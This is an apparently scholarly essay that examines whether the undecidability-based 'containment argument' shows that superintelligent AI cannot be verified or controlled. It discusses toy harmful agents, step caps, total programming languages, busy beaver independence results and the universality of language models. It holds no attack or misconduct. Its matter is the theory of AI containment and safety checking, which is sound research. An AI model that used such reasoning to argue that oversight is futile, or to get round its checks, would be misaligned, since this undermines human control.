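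## What universality implies about one particular agent

A developer deciding whether an agent is safe has one particular program to examine, whereas the theorem in the containment argument covers all programs. Whether universality closes that gap depends on what the developer wants to know. Four questions are easy to confuse:

- Does this agent harm anyone on this input?
- On which inputs does this agent harm anyone?
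- Does this agent ever harm anyone?
- Which of all programs harm anyone, and on which inputs?

Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable, so whether one agent harms anyone on one input cannot be undecidable. The same is true of whether the agent ever harms anyone, because that question has a single answer even though it covers infinitely many inputs. That answer may still be extremely hard to find, or have no proof.

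The other two questions each cover infinitely many cases. Theorem 1 shows that the question about all programs is undecidable. Whether the question about all inputs to one agent is decidable depends on the agent.

The questions also matter for different decisions. Someone deciding whether to release an agent needs to know whether it ever harms anyone, while someone screening each input after release, as the Control function does, needs to know which inputs are harmful.

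### Three small agents

Each of these agents receives a pair (P, x), a program and an input for it. An agent harms someone if and only if it carries out HarmHumans, the harmful operation in the containment argument.

- Agent A runs P on x. If P halts, A prints the result and stops.
- Agent B runs P on x. If P halts, B carries out HarmHumans and stops.
- Agent C runs P on x for at most a million steps. If P halts within that time, C carries out HarmHumans. Otherwise C just stops.

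Agent A can simulate any program, and it accepts any program as input. It is also provably harmless, because its only action outside its own memory is printing, and HarmHumans appears nowhere in its code. Running an input program P can't change this. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same fact when they treat the first line of HaltHarm, which executes T(I), as harmless.

A satisfies every part of Assumption 2. It can simulate a universal machine, its inputs include every program with every input, and its programmer could have written it in a language that contains HarmHumans without ever using that operation. Yet Harm(A, D) is FALSE for every D. An agent can therefore satisfy the assumption even when anyone can tell whether it will harm humans, so the corollary about superintelligent machines does not follow from Assumption 2 and Theorem 1.

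Universality does make it undecidable whether A will print anything on a given input. This is inconvenient for users, who may not know how long to wait for a printout.

Printed text can do harm. P could print a recipe for a poison, and a reader could follow it. But the result of P then leads to harm through a larger system, made up of A and a reader who acts on what A prints. If A instead keeps the result in its memory and only switches on a small light when it has finished, it can still simulate any program, and a reader has nothing to follow.

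Agent B is the same program as HaltHarm. Theorem 1 is about all programs, but its proof fixes R as HaltHarm and varies only D. A single fixed agent can therefore have an undecidable set of harmful inputs.

Even so, we can easily tell that B is sometimes harmful, because it harms someone whenever P stops immediately. A developer deciding whether to release B needs no further information. Undecidability is a problem only for someone who insists on using B and wants to block all the harmful inputs and no others.

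Agent C contains the same interpreter as B, with a step counter added. We can find out whether C harms anyone on (P, x) by running P on x for a million steps and checking whether it halts. This test always gives the right answer, so the set of C's harmful inputs is decidable. C cannot simulate every program, because it treats a program that halts after 1,000,001 steps like one that never halts.

The size of the limit does not affect decidability. The limit can even be part of the input, so that C receives (P, x, n) and runs P for at most n steps, and the check still ends. But the user must then choose n, and no algorithm can always choose one large enough for P to finish.

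C is also relevant to anyone worried about B. B can take only a limited number of steps in a century, so whether it will harm anyone within the next century is a question about C with that number as its limit, and it is decidable. The undecidable question is whether B will ever cause harm. Even the decidable question is impractical to answer by simulation, which could take a century on a computer no faster than B's.

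### The missing premise

A proof that some agent R has undecidable harmful inputs, if it goes by way of the halting problem, needs an always-halting program θ that turns each pair (P, x) into an input for R such that

R harms someone on θ(P, x) if and only if P halts on x.

This breaks down into two claims:

1. On the input θ(P, x), R's simulation of P finishes if and only if P halts on x.
2. On that input, R harms someone if and only if the simulation finishes.

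If R can simulate any program, the first claim is true. The second does not follow from the definition of a superintelligent machine or from Assumption 2. It needs the further premise that the simulated program must govern a harmful action. Only the first claim holds for A, and both hold for B. Only the second holds for C, because C harms someone whenever its simulation reaches the end of P, but the simulation sometimes stops too early.

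"Govern" has to mean that harm occurs if and only if the simulation finishes. An agent that harms someone as soon as it is switched on, and then runs whatever program it has received, is universal and very dangerous. But the set of its harmful inputs is decidable, because it contains every input.

Harm could also depend on a program failing to finish. Suppose that a hospital's alarm, like the street lights on a single processor, has to wait for the current program to end. If patients came to harm only when the alarm never sounded, the harmful inputs would be the pairs for which P runs forever, and the set of those pairs is undecidable. In a real hospital, patients would come to harm after a definite delay, say ten minutes, so running P for ten minutes would show whether the input was harmful.

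The missing premise is that, for every program, there is an input on which the agent waits for that program as long as necessary and then does harm if and only if it finishes. A defender could argue that any useful agent satisfies this premise, because an agent that never acted on its calculations would be pointless. That is a good reason to expect some calculations to govern some actions, but the premise covers every program. An agent that abandons long calculations or reviews a result before acting on it does not satisfy the premise. Whether an agent does either depends on its design and cannot be inferred from its universality.

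### Agents that are not universal

The inference also fails in reverse. An agent's harmful inputs can be undecidable even if its developer has made sure that it is not universal. Results that the logician Emil Post published in 1944 can be used to construct a counterexample.

We can number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and treat each as printing a list of whole numbers, which may be empty or endless. We run all of them side by side, and the first time program e prints a number greater than 2e, we add that number to a blacklist. Suppose an agent receives a number k, carries out this process, and harms someone if k ever joins the blacklist. If k never joins, the agent runs forever.

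Infinitely many numbers are harmless. A number no greater than 2k can join the blacklist only because of one of the k programs numbered 0 to k − 1, and each program adds at most one number, so at least k + 1 of the numbers from 0 to 2k never join. But any program that prints infinitely many different numbers must print at least one that joins the blacklist, because it eventually prints one large enough to be added.

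It follows that the harmful inputs are undecidable. If an algorithm could decide them, a program could use it to print every harmless number and nothing else. That program would print infinitely many numbers, so one of them would be on the blacklist, which is a contradiction.

The agent is nevertheless not universal. Suppose it were. Then there would be an always-halting program θ such that P halts on x if and only if θ(P, x) is on the blacklist. Using θ, we could print an endless list of harmless numbers, as follows:

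1. Take the harmless numbers printed so far (at the start there are none).
2. Write a program Q that computes θ(Q, Q), halts if the result is one of those numbers, and otherwise runs forever.
3. If Q halted, θ(Q, Q) would be on the blacklist, yet it would also be one of the harmless numbers. So Q runs forever, which means that θ(Q, Q) is harmless and is not on the list yet.
4. Print θ(Q, Q) and start again.

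But any endless list of different numbers includes a blacklisted one, so θ cannot exist.

This agent contains an interpreter and spends all its time running programs. But it runs the same programs in the same order whatever its input is, so no user can make it run a program of their choice.

Someone with a perfect checker for this agent could still solve the halting problem, but only by asking the checker many questions about each case. Post asked whether there is an undecidable problem whose "yes" cases a program can list, but whose answers would not be enough to solve the halting problem, however many questions one asked. This question became known as Post's problem, and Albert Muchnik in 1956 and Richard Friedberg in 1957 independently proved that the answer is yes.

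They constructed two sets of numbers, X and Y, such that a program can list each set but a perfect checker for either one is not enough to decide the other. For each program that might decide X using a checker for Y, the construction keeps some number out of X until the program answers that the number is not in X. It then adds the number to X and avoids changing the part of Y that the program checked, so the answer stays wrong. It does the same for programs that might decide Y. These requirements sometimes conflict, so the construction ranks them and lets work on a higher-ranked one undo work on a lower-ranked one. This happens to each requirement only finitely many times, so each is eventually met.

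If an agent harms someone exactly when its input is in X, its set of harmful inputs is undecidable, but no reduction from the halting problem can show this. Every known set like X is artificial, so a developer is unlikely to build such an agent by accident. Still, a proof that an agent is not universal would not establish which of its inputs are harmful. C's harmful inputs are decidable because C has a step limit, and a developer would need to point to a similar feature to show the same for another agent.

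### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The most common reply to the containment argument is that its theorem covers arbitrary programs, while engineers work on particular ones. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that people have formally verified software as complicated as an operating system.

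The comparison works well for whether an agent ever harms anyone, which is a single statement like Pythagoras' theorem, but not for which inputs are harmful, because B is a particular program too. CSER argues that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That seems too optimistic, since B has only two lines, and any system that runs other people's code and waits for it to finish has the same structure, although what it does next is usually harmless.

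CSER rejects only the claim that predicting advanced AI is impossible in principle. It does not argue that prediction will be easy, and it says that complex programs with unintended consequences are "a great potential source of risk".

In the forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, someone who co-wrote CSER's response puts the objection more sharply, arguing that this type of reasoning proves too much because it implies that nobody can show any property of any program. The objection is good against arguments that go straight from Rice's theorem to a conclusion about one agent. It is less fair to Alfonseca and colleagues, who explain in their list of definitions that the halting result means only that not every program can be predicted to halt.

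*On Controllability of AI* argues that AI safety, like cryptography, should focus on the worst case, which it takes to be a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. On that view, it is not enough that some programs are easy to check. The paper accepts, for example, that someone can verify a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses from its source code.

The analogy with cryptography is imperfect. A cipher's designers have to prepare for the worst attack because the attacker chooses it, but a developer chooses which agent to build and can choose one that is easy to check. The argument is stronger for an agent that writes its own successors, because the developer no longer chooses those programs and a check made in advance would have to cover everything the agent might write.

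Fox raises a different objection, which concerns classes of programs. Alfonseca and colleagues give "display superintelligence" as an example of a property that Rice's theorem makes undecidable. Fox replies that intelligence probably depends on speed. He suggests that people would think ChatGPT less intelligent if it took a year to answer each query, even if its answers were just as good. If so, intelligence, like containment on Fox's definition, is not a semantic property, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Fox makes the same point about morality, since a self-driving bus that deliberates for too long in an emergency may kill its passengers. He concludes that no one has proved whether an algorithm could recognise intelligent machines.

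He is right that Rice's theorem does not settle this, but a different reduction comes close. Given an intelligent program G, any program P and any input x, we can write a new program that, on an input m symbols long, first runs P on x for m steps. If P has halted by then, the new program answers "0"; otherwise it answers as G would. The new program is only somewhat slower than G. If P never halts on x, the new program always answers as G does, but if P halts after t steps, it answers "0" to every input of t symbols or more.

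If a program must give sensible answers to inputs of every length to count as intelligent, and the definition allows extra running time, then an algorithm that recognised intelligent programs would solve the halting problem. If the definition covers only inputs up to a fixed length and sets a time limit for answering, a tester could in principle try every input, so intelligence would be decidable. Decidability here depends more on the limits on length and time than on whether intelligence is a semantic property.

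Fox also proves that a class of programs remains undecidable if it consists of a non-empty semantic class plus a finite number of exceptions. This holds because a checker could store a list of the exceptions. For the same reason, engineers could verify a million agents one at a time without contradicting Theorem 1 or making the general problem easier.

### Single agents whose safety has no proof

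Defenders of the containment argument can best reply that even a single program can be impossible to prove harmless. Consider an agent that ignores its input and works through all the consequences of ZF, the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. It harms someone only if it derives 0 = 1, so it is harmless if and only if ZF is consistent, which nearly all mathematicians believe. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. So if the agent is harmless, ZF cannot prove that it is.

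*The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), a survey, describes an even more awkward case, a machine that lists the theorems of a consistent set of axioms and stops if it finds a theorem stating that the machine never stops. If it found that theorem, it would stop, and the axioms could also prove that it stops, because that requires checking only a finite calculation. The axioms would then be inconsistent. So the machine runs forever, and the axioms cannot prove that it does. The corresponding agent would search for a proof that it is harmless and harm someone if it found one.

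Programs like these can be small. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published a 7,910-state machine in 2016 that, as far as anyone knows, never halts, although ZF cannot prove this if ZF is consistent. Stefan O'Rear reduced the number of states to 748 the same year. Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025, and four more records followed in October 2026, several with help from AI models. The last, on 21 October, was Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine.

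A 192-state machine followed on 16 November. As theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on Mastodon, it halts if and only if a different set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent, so it can also prove that this machine never halts.

These machines also limit what anyone can prove about busy beavers. Let BB(n) be the most steps that any halting n-state machine takes from a blank tape. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson explains that any fixed set of axioms can settle only finitely many of these values. If ZF could prove the value of BB(215), it could also prove that Reshetnikov's machine never halts, because the proof would only need to show that the machine is still running after that many steps. The threshold may be much lower than 215 states, and in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* Aaronson asks whether 20 are enough.

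Stronger axioms don't solve the problem. If we add the axiom that ZF is consistent, the agent searching for a proof of 0 = 1 is provably harmless, but there is another harmless agent that the new system can't prove harmless. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine, from February 2026, that plays the same role for a system much stronger than ZF.

The defenders are right that a particular agent's safety may have no proof, but universality is not the cause. The machines with 7,910 and 215 states start on a blank tape and carry out one fixed search, without needing a program to run. Agent A runs every program it receives, yet it can be proved harmless in one sentence. An agent's safety is unprovable in the way described here only if a harmful action depends on the result of an endless search.

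A long record of failed attempts to prove whether a machine halts doesn't show that no proof exists, either. People had been stuck for years on the unsettled five-state machines that Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned. bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* traces the list to Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, whose 2003 program settled all but 43 machines. Proofs have since settled all 43. *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Stérin and The bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) describes using Coq, a program that checks proofs, to determine whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. In July 2026 contributors finished translating the proof for a second checker, Lean, mostly with Anthropic's Claude. The last parts they translated dealt with two of Skelet's machines, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

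The six-state case is still open. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counted 608 unsettled machines on 30 October 2026, treating equivalent ones as the same. The best known is Antihydra, discovered in 2024. It starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, which would make halting less and less likely as the sequence goes on. Mathematicians therefore expect Antihydra to run forever, but they have no proof, and nobody knows whether ZF can prove it.

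An agent programmed to harm someone only after Antihydra finished running would almost certainly be safe, but no one can currently prove it. A developer who wanted a proof could refuse to let any dangerous action depend on a calculation like this. That would rule out some harmless agents, and how serious a drawback this is depends on whether a superintelligent agent needs such calculations to do its work.

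## Whether superintelligence requires universality

Some people argue that a superintelligent agent would have to be universal because humans are, and others argue that only a universal system could be generally intelligent. If either group is right, developers can't escape the containment argument by building a superintelligence that isn't universal.

The argument from human ability is that a clerk with enough paper can follow any program. An agent that could not do this would be worse than a person at that task, so perhaps it would not count as superintelligent.

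But the clerk has this ability only if he never dies. Working day and night at one step per second, a real clerk would complete about 3.2 billion steps in a century. An agent that stopped every program after a trillion steps would not be universal, but it could finish every program that he could. Bostrom's definition also requires superiority only in "practically every field", and following rule books forever could be an exception.

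### Presburger arithmetic and general intelligence

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, argue that nobody can fully align advanced AI with human values, and that we should instead let agents with different goals keep one another in check. They write that artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, "must be computationally universal" because it has to express many kinds of behaviour and solve many kinds of problems. They consider systems limited to "Presburger arithmetic or similar frameworks" predictable but too weak for general intelligence.

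The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), is more cautious. It says that AGI is "assumed presumably" to need enough expressive power for the paper's theorems to apply, and its main text no longer mentions Presburger arithmetic.

Presburger arithmetic is a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition but no multiplication. Its sentences can use "and", "or", "not", "for every number" and "there is a number". For example, this sentence means that coins worth 3 and 5 can make up any amount from 8 upwards:

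For every n ≥ 8, there are numbers x and y such that n = (x + x + x) + (y + y + y + y + y).

The theory can express three times x as x + x + x, but it can't express the product of two unknown numbers, so it can't express that a number is prime.

In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that an algorithm can decide whether any such sentence is true. The algorithm replaces each "there is" or "for every" clause in turn with an equivalent condition on the remaining numbers. For example, "there is an x such that n = x + x" becomes "n is divisible by 2". This eventually leaves only statements about particular numbers, which the algorithm can check by calculation. If we add multiplication to the theory, no algorithm can decide every sentence, because some sentences then state that a given Turing machine halts.

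Even Presburger arithmetic, though decidable, cannot always be decided in practice. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every algorithm that decides it needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentences of n symbols, where c is a positive constant.

### Limits on theories and limits on agents

A theory is a set of sentences, whereas an agent is a program that receives inputs and acts. To apply a conclusion about theories to agents, we would need to know that an agent is universal if and only if it works with an undecidable theory, but neither direction of that claim is true.

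A counter machine stores a few whole numbers and can add 1 to a number, subtract 1, or check whether a number is zero. Presburger arithmetic can describe each of these steps exactly, yet Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that counter machines can simulate any Turing machine. They are universal because they can repeat these simple steps without limit.

An agent can also reason in an undecidable theory without being universal. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers with addition and multiplication, is undecidable. Suppose an agent receives a statement about whole numbers and checks every possible proof of up to a million symbols. It always halts, because there are only finitely many texts up to that length and checking each one is mechanical. So it isn't universal, but it can prove theorems that can't be expressed in Presburger arithmetic.

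There is also a wide range of computational power between Presburger arithmetic and a universal machine. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Wikipedia's *Primitive recursive* lists division, factorials, exponentials and the nth prime as examples, along with most of the computable functions that mathematicians study. Programs of this kind always halt, so none of them is universal. Presburger arithmetic may well be too weak for general intelligence, but that doesn't show that every system weaker than a universal machine is too weak.

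Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, bases his distinction between narrow and general AI on a similar idea. He describes narrow AI as working with continuous or decidable structures, such as the theory of real closed fields, which covers addition, multiplication and order for the real numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that this theory is decidable. It is decidable even though it includes multiplication, because its formulas can't define the set of whole numbers. According to Gumbau Mezquita, general AI must be able to express computable functions in general, so it needs whole numbers and contains Peano arithmetic.

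He adds, mistakenly, that a system becomes Turing-complete once it "accepts discrete iterated multiplication". A factorial is an iterated multiplication (5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5), and a program can compute it with one loop of fixed length. If he were right, a pocket calculator with a factorial key would be Turing-complete. The theory of whole numbers with addition and multiplication is undecidable, but a machine can multiply whole numbers without being able to settle every question about them.

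Gumbau Mezquita also makes universality part of his definition of AGI, as Alfonseca and colleagues did with superintelligence. He defines a genuine AGI as Turing-complete and able to keep modifying itself without limit, and he classes a system that has permanently stopped changing what it computes as narrow. By this definition, an AI that outperformed every scientist would be narrow if its developers had frozen its program. The definition gives no reason to think that a superintelligence must be universal, though his theorems about finite and self-modifying systems are a separate matter.

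Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues make another argument without mentioning formal theories. They imagine an agent, built on a language model, that works much like HaltHarm. It simulates a Turing machine M, and its answers settle down if and only if M halts. So no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether its answers will settle. They then extend this conclusion to "any LLM AI agent". But the argument shows only that some agents could behave like this, not that a generally intelligent agent would have to.

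### Problems that are not arbitrary

In response to the universality premise, CSER writes that "the problems we face and are interested in are not arbitrary". It argues that an AI would not need to run arbitrary programs to surpass people at every task they routinely face. It also questions whether a system that systematically ran arbitrary programs would count as superintelligent, because an intelligent system would choose programs that were likely to finish and to help it.

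The word "routinely" is the weak point in this reply. People hope that a superintelligence would also do research, which often involves searches that may never end. For example, a program that looks for a counterexample to a conjecture halts only if one exists. Often nobody knows in advance whether such a program will finish, and an agent that refused to run it might miss a discovery.

But an agent can also search for a limited time. Suppose we take a universal agent that everyone agrees is superintelligent and add a counter, which needs about 100 bits of memory, that stops it for good after 10^30 steps. Until then, the capped agent makes the same calculations and takes the same actions as the original, apart from a slight delay for counting. Yet it is not universal, just as agent C, with its limit of a million steps, was not.

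A single processor running ten billion steps per second would take about 3 trillion years to reach the cap, more than 200 times the age of the universe. An agent that used many processors would reach it sooner if all their steps were counted together. A data centre running 10^21 steps per second would take about 32 years. The designers could then raise the cap to 10^40 steps, which the same data centre would take over 300 billion years to reach. This would add only 33 bits to the counter.

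If superintelligence depends on what an agent can achieve in practice, the capped agent is superintelligent too. Someone could still define superintelligence to require universality, but no one would ever observe a difference between the two agents.

Gumbau Mezquita objects to a related proposal, to let an agent plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. He argues that this would blind the agent to long-term consequences. That is a fair criticism of short planning horizons, but a cap on computation doesn't limit how far ahead an agent can look. For example, estimating what an investment will be worth in 200 years takes only a few multiplications.

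The cap must cover the agent's whole working life. If the cap applied to each task separately, an agent that could leave notes for itself could continue an unfinished program in the next task. With unlimited memory and unlimited tasks, the agent could then simulate any program.

The example also shows that making an agent non-universal does little by itself to make it safer. The capped agent can do anything harmful that the original could do in the same number of steps. CSER is right that a superintelligence doesn't have to be universal, but developers would need more specific restrictions to make one easier to check.

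### Programming with only total programs

A cap is a crude way to make a program total. A total programming language instead accepts only programs that halt, usually by requiring a function to call itself only on a smaller part of its input.

Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, argued that functional programming should work this way. A functional program is a set of equations, which programmers can use both to calculate results and to reason about them algebraically. Turner argues in *Total Functional Programming* that programs that may never finish undermine this reasoning. Seo's (2015) summary of Turner's argument, *Total functional programming*, gives the example of the function loop(n) = 1 + loop(n). If we set n to 0 and subtract loop(0) from both sides, we get 0 = 1. The algebra fails because loop(0) never produces a number. A total language would reject the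 definition.

Telford and Turner (2000) listed other advantages. Programmers can prove facts about their programs by simple induction, without worrying about undefined values. The order in which a computer evaluates the parts of an expression doesn't affect the answer, which makes programs easier to debug and to split between processors.

One objection is that some programs, such as operating systems, are meant to run indefinitely. Turner dealt with this by distinguishing data, which is finite, from codata, which may be infinite. An agent could produce an endless stream of actions as codata, provided each action took a finite time to compute.

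This makes total languages more useful, but questions about total programs can still be undecidable. For example, a total program can output a stream that repeats "not yet" until some program P halts, and no algorithm can decide for every P whether the output will ever change.

### What total languages cannot do

Meyer and Ritchie (1967) observed that a language powerful enough to describe arbitrarily complex computations must also be able to describe ones that never halt. So any language in which every program halts leaves out some functions that an always-halting program in another language could compute.

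In *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, Ding and Zhang (2024) give a short proof of the underlying theorem. Suppose a total program u could run every total program, so that u(p, x) was always the result of p on x. We could then write a program d with d(x) = u(x, x) + 1. Since u always halts, d does too. But running d on its own text gives d(d) = u(d, d) + 1 = d(d) + 1, which is impossible. The same argument shows that a total language can't express its own interpreter if the language treats programs as ordinary data and can add 1.

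The functions that a total language leaves out may not matter much in practice. According to *Primitive recursive*, a function is primitive recursive if some program computes it within a primitive recursive time limit. These limits include 2^n, 2^(2^n), and even a tower of n twos, where n is the length of the input. So if a function can't be computed with loops of fixed length, any program that computes it must exceed each of these limits on some inputs.

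The length of programs could be a bigger problem. In *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014), the computer scientist Robert Harper discusses a theorem that Manuel Blum proved in 1967. The theorem applies to any total language L for functions on whole numbers, and any computable rate of growth f, such as f(n) = 2^(2^n). It implies that L can express some function whose shortest program in L has more than f(n) symbols, but which can be written in n symbols in a language that allows endless loops.

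We can prove this by constructing such a function, assuming that f is increasing and that L can express any finite table of values:

1. Choose a large number m and list all the programs in L that have at most f(m) symbols.
2. Let g(i) be one more than the output of the ith program on input i. When the list runs out, let g(i) be 0.
3. Every program on the list disagrees with g somewhere, so any program for g in L has more than f(m) symbols. There is such a program, because L can store the non-zero values of g in a table.
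4. A general language can compute g with an interpreter for L, a program for f, and the number m. Only m gets longer as we increase it, and it has only about log m digits. So if m is large enough, the whole program has fewer than m symbols.

Harper explains the difference by saying that a program in a total language has to include the reason it halts, while in a general language the programmer can prove this separately. He gives the more natural example of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. For 12 and 18, this gives 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. The method always halts because the sum of the numbers keeps shrinking. But in System T, Kurt Gödel's simple total language, every loop must count down by one, so the programmer has to add a timer, which makes the program longer and slower.

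Harper also describes a way to avoid this drawback. In Nuprl, a proof system he worked on, programmers can write an ordinary program and prove separately that it halts. Developers can therefore build an agent entirely from total programs without writing it in a total language.

A cap also avoids most of the drawback. We can make any program total by adding a counter that stops it after 10^30 steps, which lengthens it by only a small, fixed amount. The capped program gives the same answers as the original unless the original needs more than 10^30 steps. This works even if nobody can prove that the original halts. Harper mentions the Collatz problem, which had been open for decades when he wrote. It concerns a program that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. The question is whether the program stops for every starting number,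 but a capped version always does.

### Total languages that interpret themselves

An agent may need to run its own code, for example to test a change before making it. In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) constructed an interpreter for System F-omega, a total language, within F-omega itself. Computer scientists had long believed that no total language could express its own interpreter. The standard impossibility proof uses an expression that applies a program to its own code. Every expression in F-omega has a type, which determines what it can be combined with, and Brown and Palsberg found that the type rules exclude the expression the proof needs.

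In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) replied that Brown and Palsberg's definition of an interpreter was too permissive. He showed that almost any total language that can handle numbers and pairs, including System T, has a self-interpreter under that definition. Roughly, the code given to his interpreter already contains the answer, so the interpreter does hardly any computation. Bauer admitted that he had "abused the definition" and that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter had a better structure than his, and he asked for a definition that would capture the difference.

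Ding and Zhang considered interpreters that are more like the ones programmers use, which receive a program as text, check its types themselves and report any errors. They proved that F-omega can't express such an interpreter together with a basic operation for joining two pieces of code. They stressed that this doesn't contradict Brown and Palsberg's result, because the two results define an interpreter differently.

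A limit on the number of steps helps here as well. Greg Brown's *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* describes a System T program that simplifies other System T programs until it runs out of "fuel", a budget it receives at the start. An agent written in a total language could test its own code in the same way, although some tests would run out of fuel before they finished.

### Human-level performance instead of universality

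Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove an impossibility result that assumes human-level performance instead of universality. They consider systems that either answer a question or reply "don't know", and define three properties:

- A system is safe if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
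- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest case, a system A always halts and must determine whether programs halt on every input. As in the proof that halting is undecidable, they write a program that runs A on the program's own text, loops forever if A classifies the program as always halting, and stops otherwise.

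If A answered that the program halts, the answer would be false. A safe A therefore doesn't give that answer, and the program halts. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof and conclude that the program halts, so a human can solve a problem that A can't.

The proof doesn't require A to be able to run any program. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program that a human can easily prove won't halt within T steps. If A is safe and trusted and runs for at most T − c steps, where c is a small constant, A must answer "don't know" about that program. If we choose T slightly larger than 10^30, this result applies to the capped agent.

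In another version, A estimates the probability that a program halts, and any estimate it gives must be accurate to within 0.25. If A always halts, then some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but A must decline to estimate that program's probability of halting.

So the theorem avoids the dispute about universality, as long as "human" means a real person. An idealised human with unlimited time could prove that any halting program halts by running it. A safe system that matched this would have some chance of answering "halts" for every program that halts, and no chance of doing so for any other program. It would be universal in effect, and we would be back to the argument about the clerk.

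The definition of AGI is very demanding because a single failure disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a huge number of useful problems. The problem that A cannot solve is designed specifically for A, and a second AI that trusted A could solve it as easily as a person could. A mathematician would face the same difficulty with a program that took her opinion as input and then did the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

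Their theorem also gives little support to the claim that nobody can verify or contain a superintelligence. "Safe" here means never giving a wrong answer, not never harming anyone. Even if the theorem holds, people can have excellent reasons to trust a system, including a proof that it is safe. The theorem implies only that such a system will fail to answer some questions that a human could answer.

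## Whether trained language models are universal

A superintelligent agent would not have to be universal, but it could be. Developers now build most AI agents on language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text. Since 2024, researchers have proved that certain existing language models are universal if simple software stores the text they produce and that text can be any length.

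### One pass and many passes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. Its context window is the number of tokens, N, that it can read at once. Most language models are transformers, neural networks in which an operation called attention passes information between positions in the text.

In one pass, a transformer runs the tokens through a fixed number of layers, each of which does a fixed amount of arithmetic. The pass has no loops, so it always ends. In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) therefore treat a trained model as a fixed function from strings of N tokens to predictions. A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^N such strings, so an enormous lookup table could replace the model.

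A single pass also has a more practical weakness. *CRANE* (2025), a paper about forcing models to answer in a set format, applies a theorem that one pass of a model with a constant number of layers can decide only problems in TC0, a class that shallow circuits can solve. One pass therefore can't determine whether a route connects two points in an arbitrarily large network, unless two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

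Autoregressive decoding removes the limit on the number of passes. The system picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The text then serves as memory for intermediate results, and is called a chain of thought when the model uses it to work through a problem before answering.

This makes a system universal only if the model can still use the text once it is longer than the window. If the system shows the model only the latest N tokens and always picks the most likely next one, that choice depends only on what is in the window. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are at most V^N possible windows, so the system must either stop or return to an earlier window and repeat itself forever, like a computer with a fixed amount of memory. It isn't universal, however well its developers trained the model.

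### Precision and memory

The question is older than transformers. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) traces it to a 1992 result by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag about recurrent networks, which update an internal state as they read each symbol. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that such networks can simulate any Turing machine if their numbers have unlimited precision, because one number with infinitely many digits can store a whole tape. If the numbers have finitely many digits, the network has only finitely many internal states and can't store an unlimited tape this way.

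Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete, but their proof assumed unlimited numerical precision. Later proofs required less precision. In 2024 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a chain of thought can simulate t steps of a Turing machine in about t tokens, with precision that grows only as the logarithm of the length of the text. Their result still required the whole chain of thought to fit in the context window.

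Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, kept the precision and number of parameters fixed and let only the window grow. They treated the window as a queue of tokens, ordered from oldest to newest, each recording a tape symbol and a state. They proved that transformers with a window proportional to s(n), where n is the length of the input and s(n) is at least n, solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that Turing machines can solve with memory proportional to s(n). The window can therefore be far shorter than the chain of thought. For example, counting from 0 to 2^n takes 2^n steps but only about n bits of memory.

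Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, studied transformers closer to those companies use, which round their numbers and blend information from many positions instead of selecting the best match. Their networks grow in depth and width with the logarithm of the simulated machine's time or memory. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format would then be precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes fixed-size transformers that run through their layers L times for each token. Because they do more computation between tokens, they need a context window and a chain of thought only about 1/L as long.

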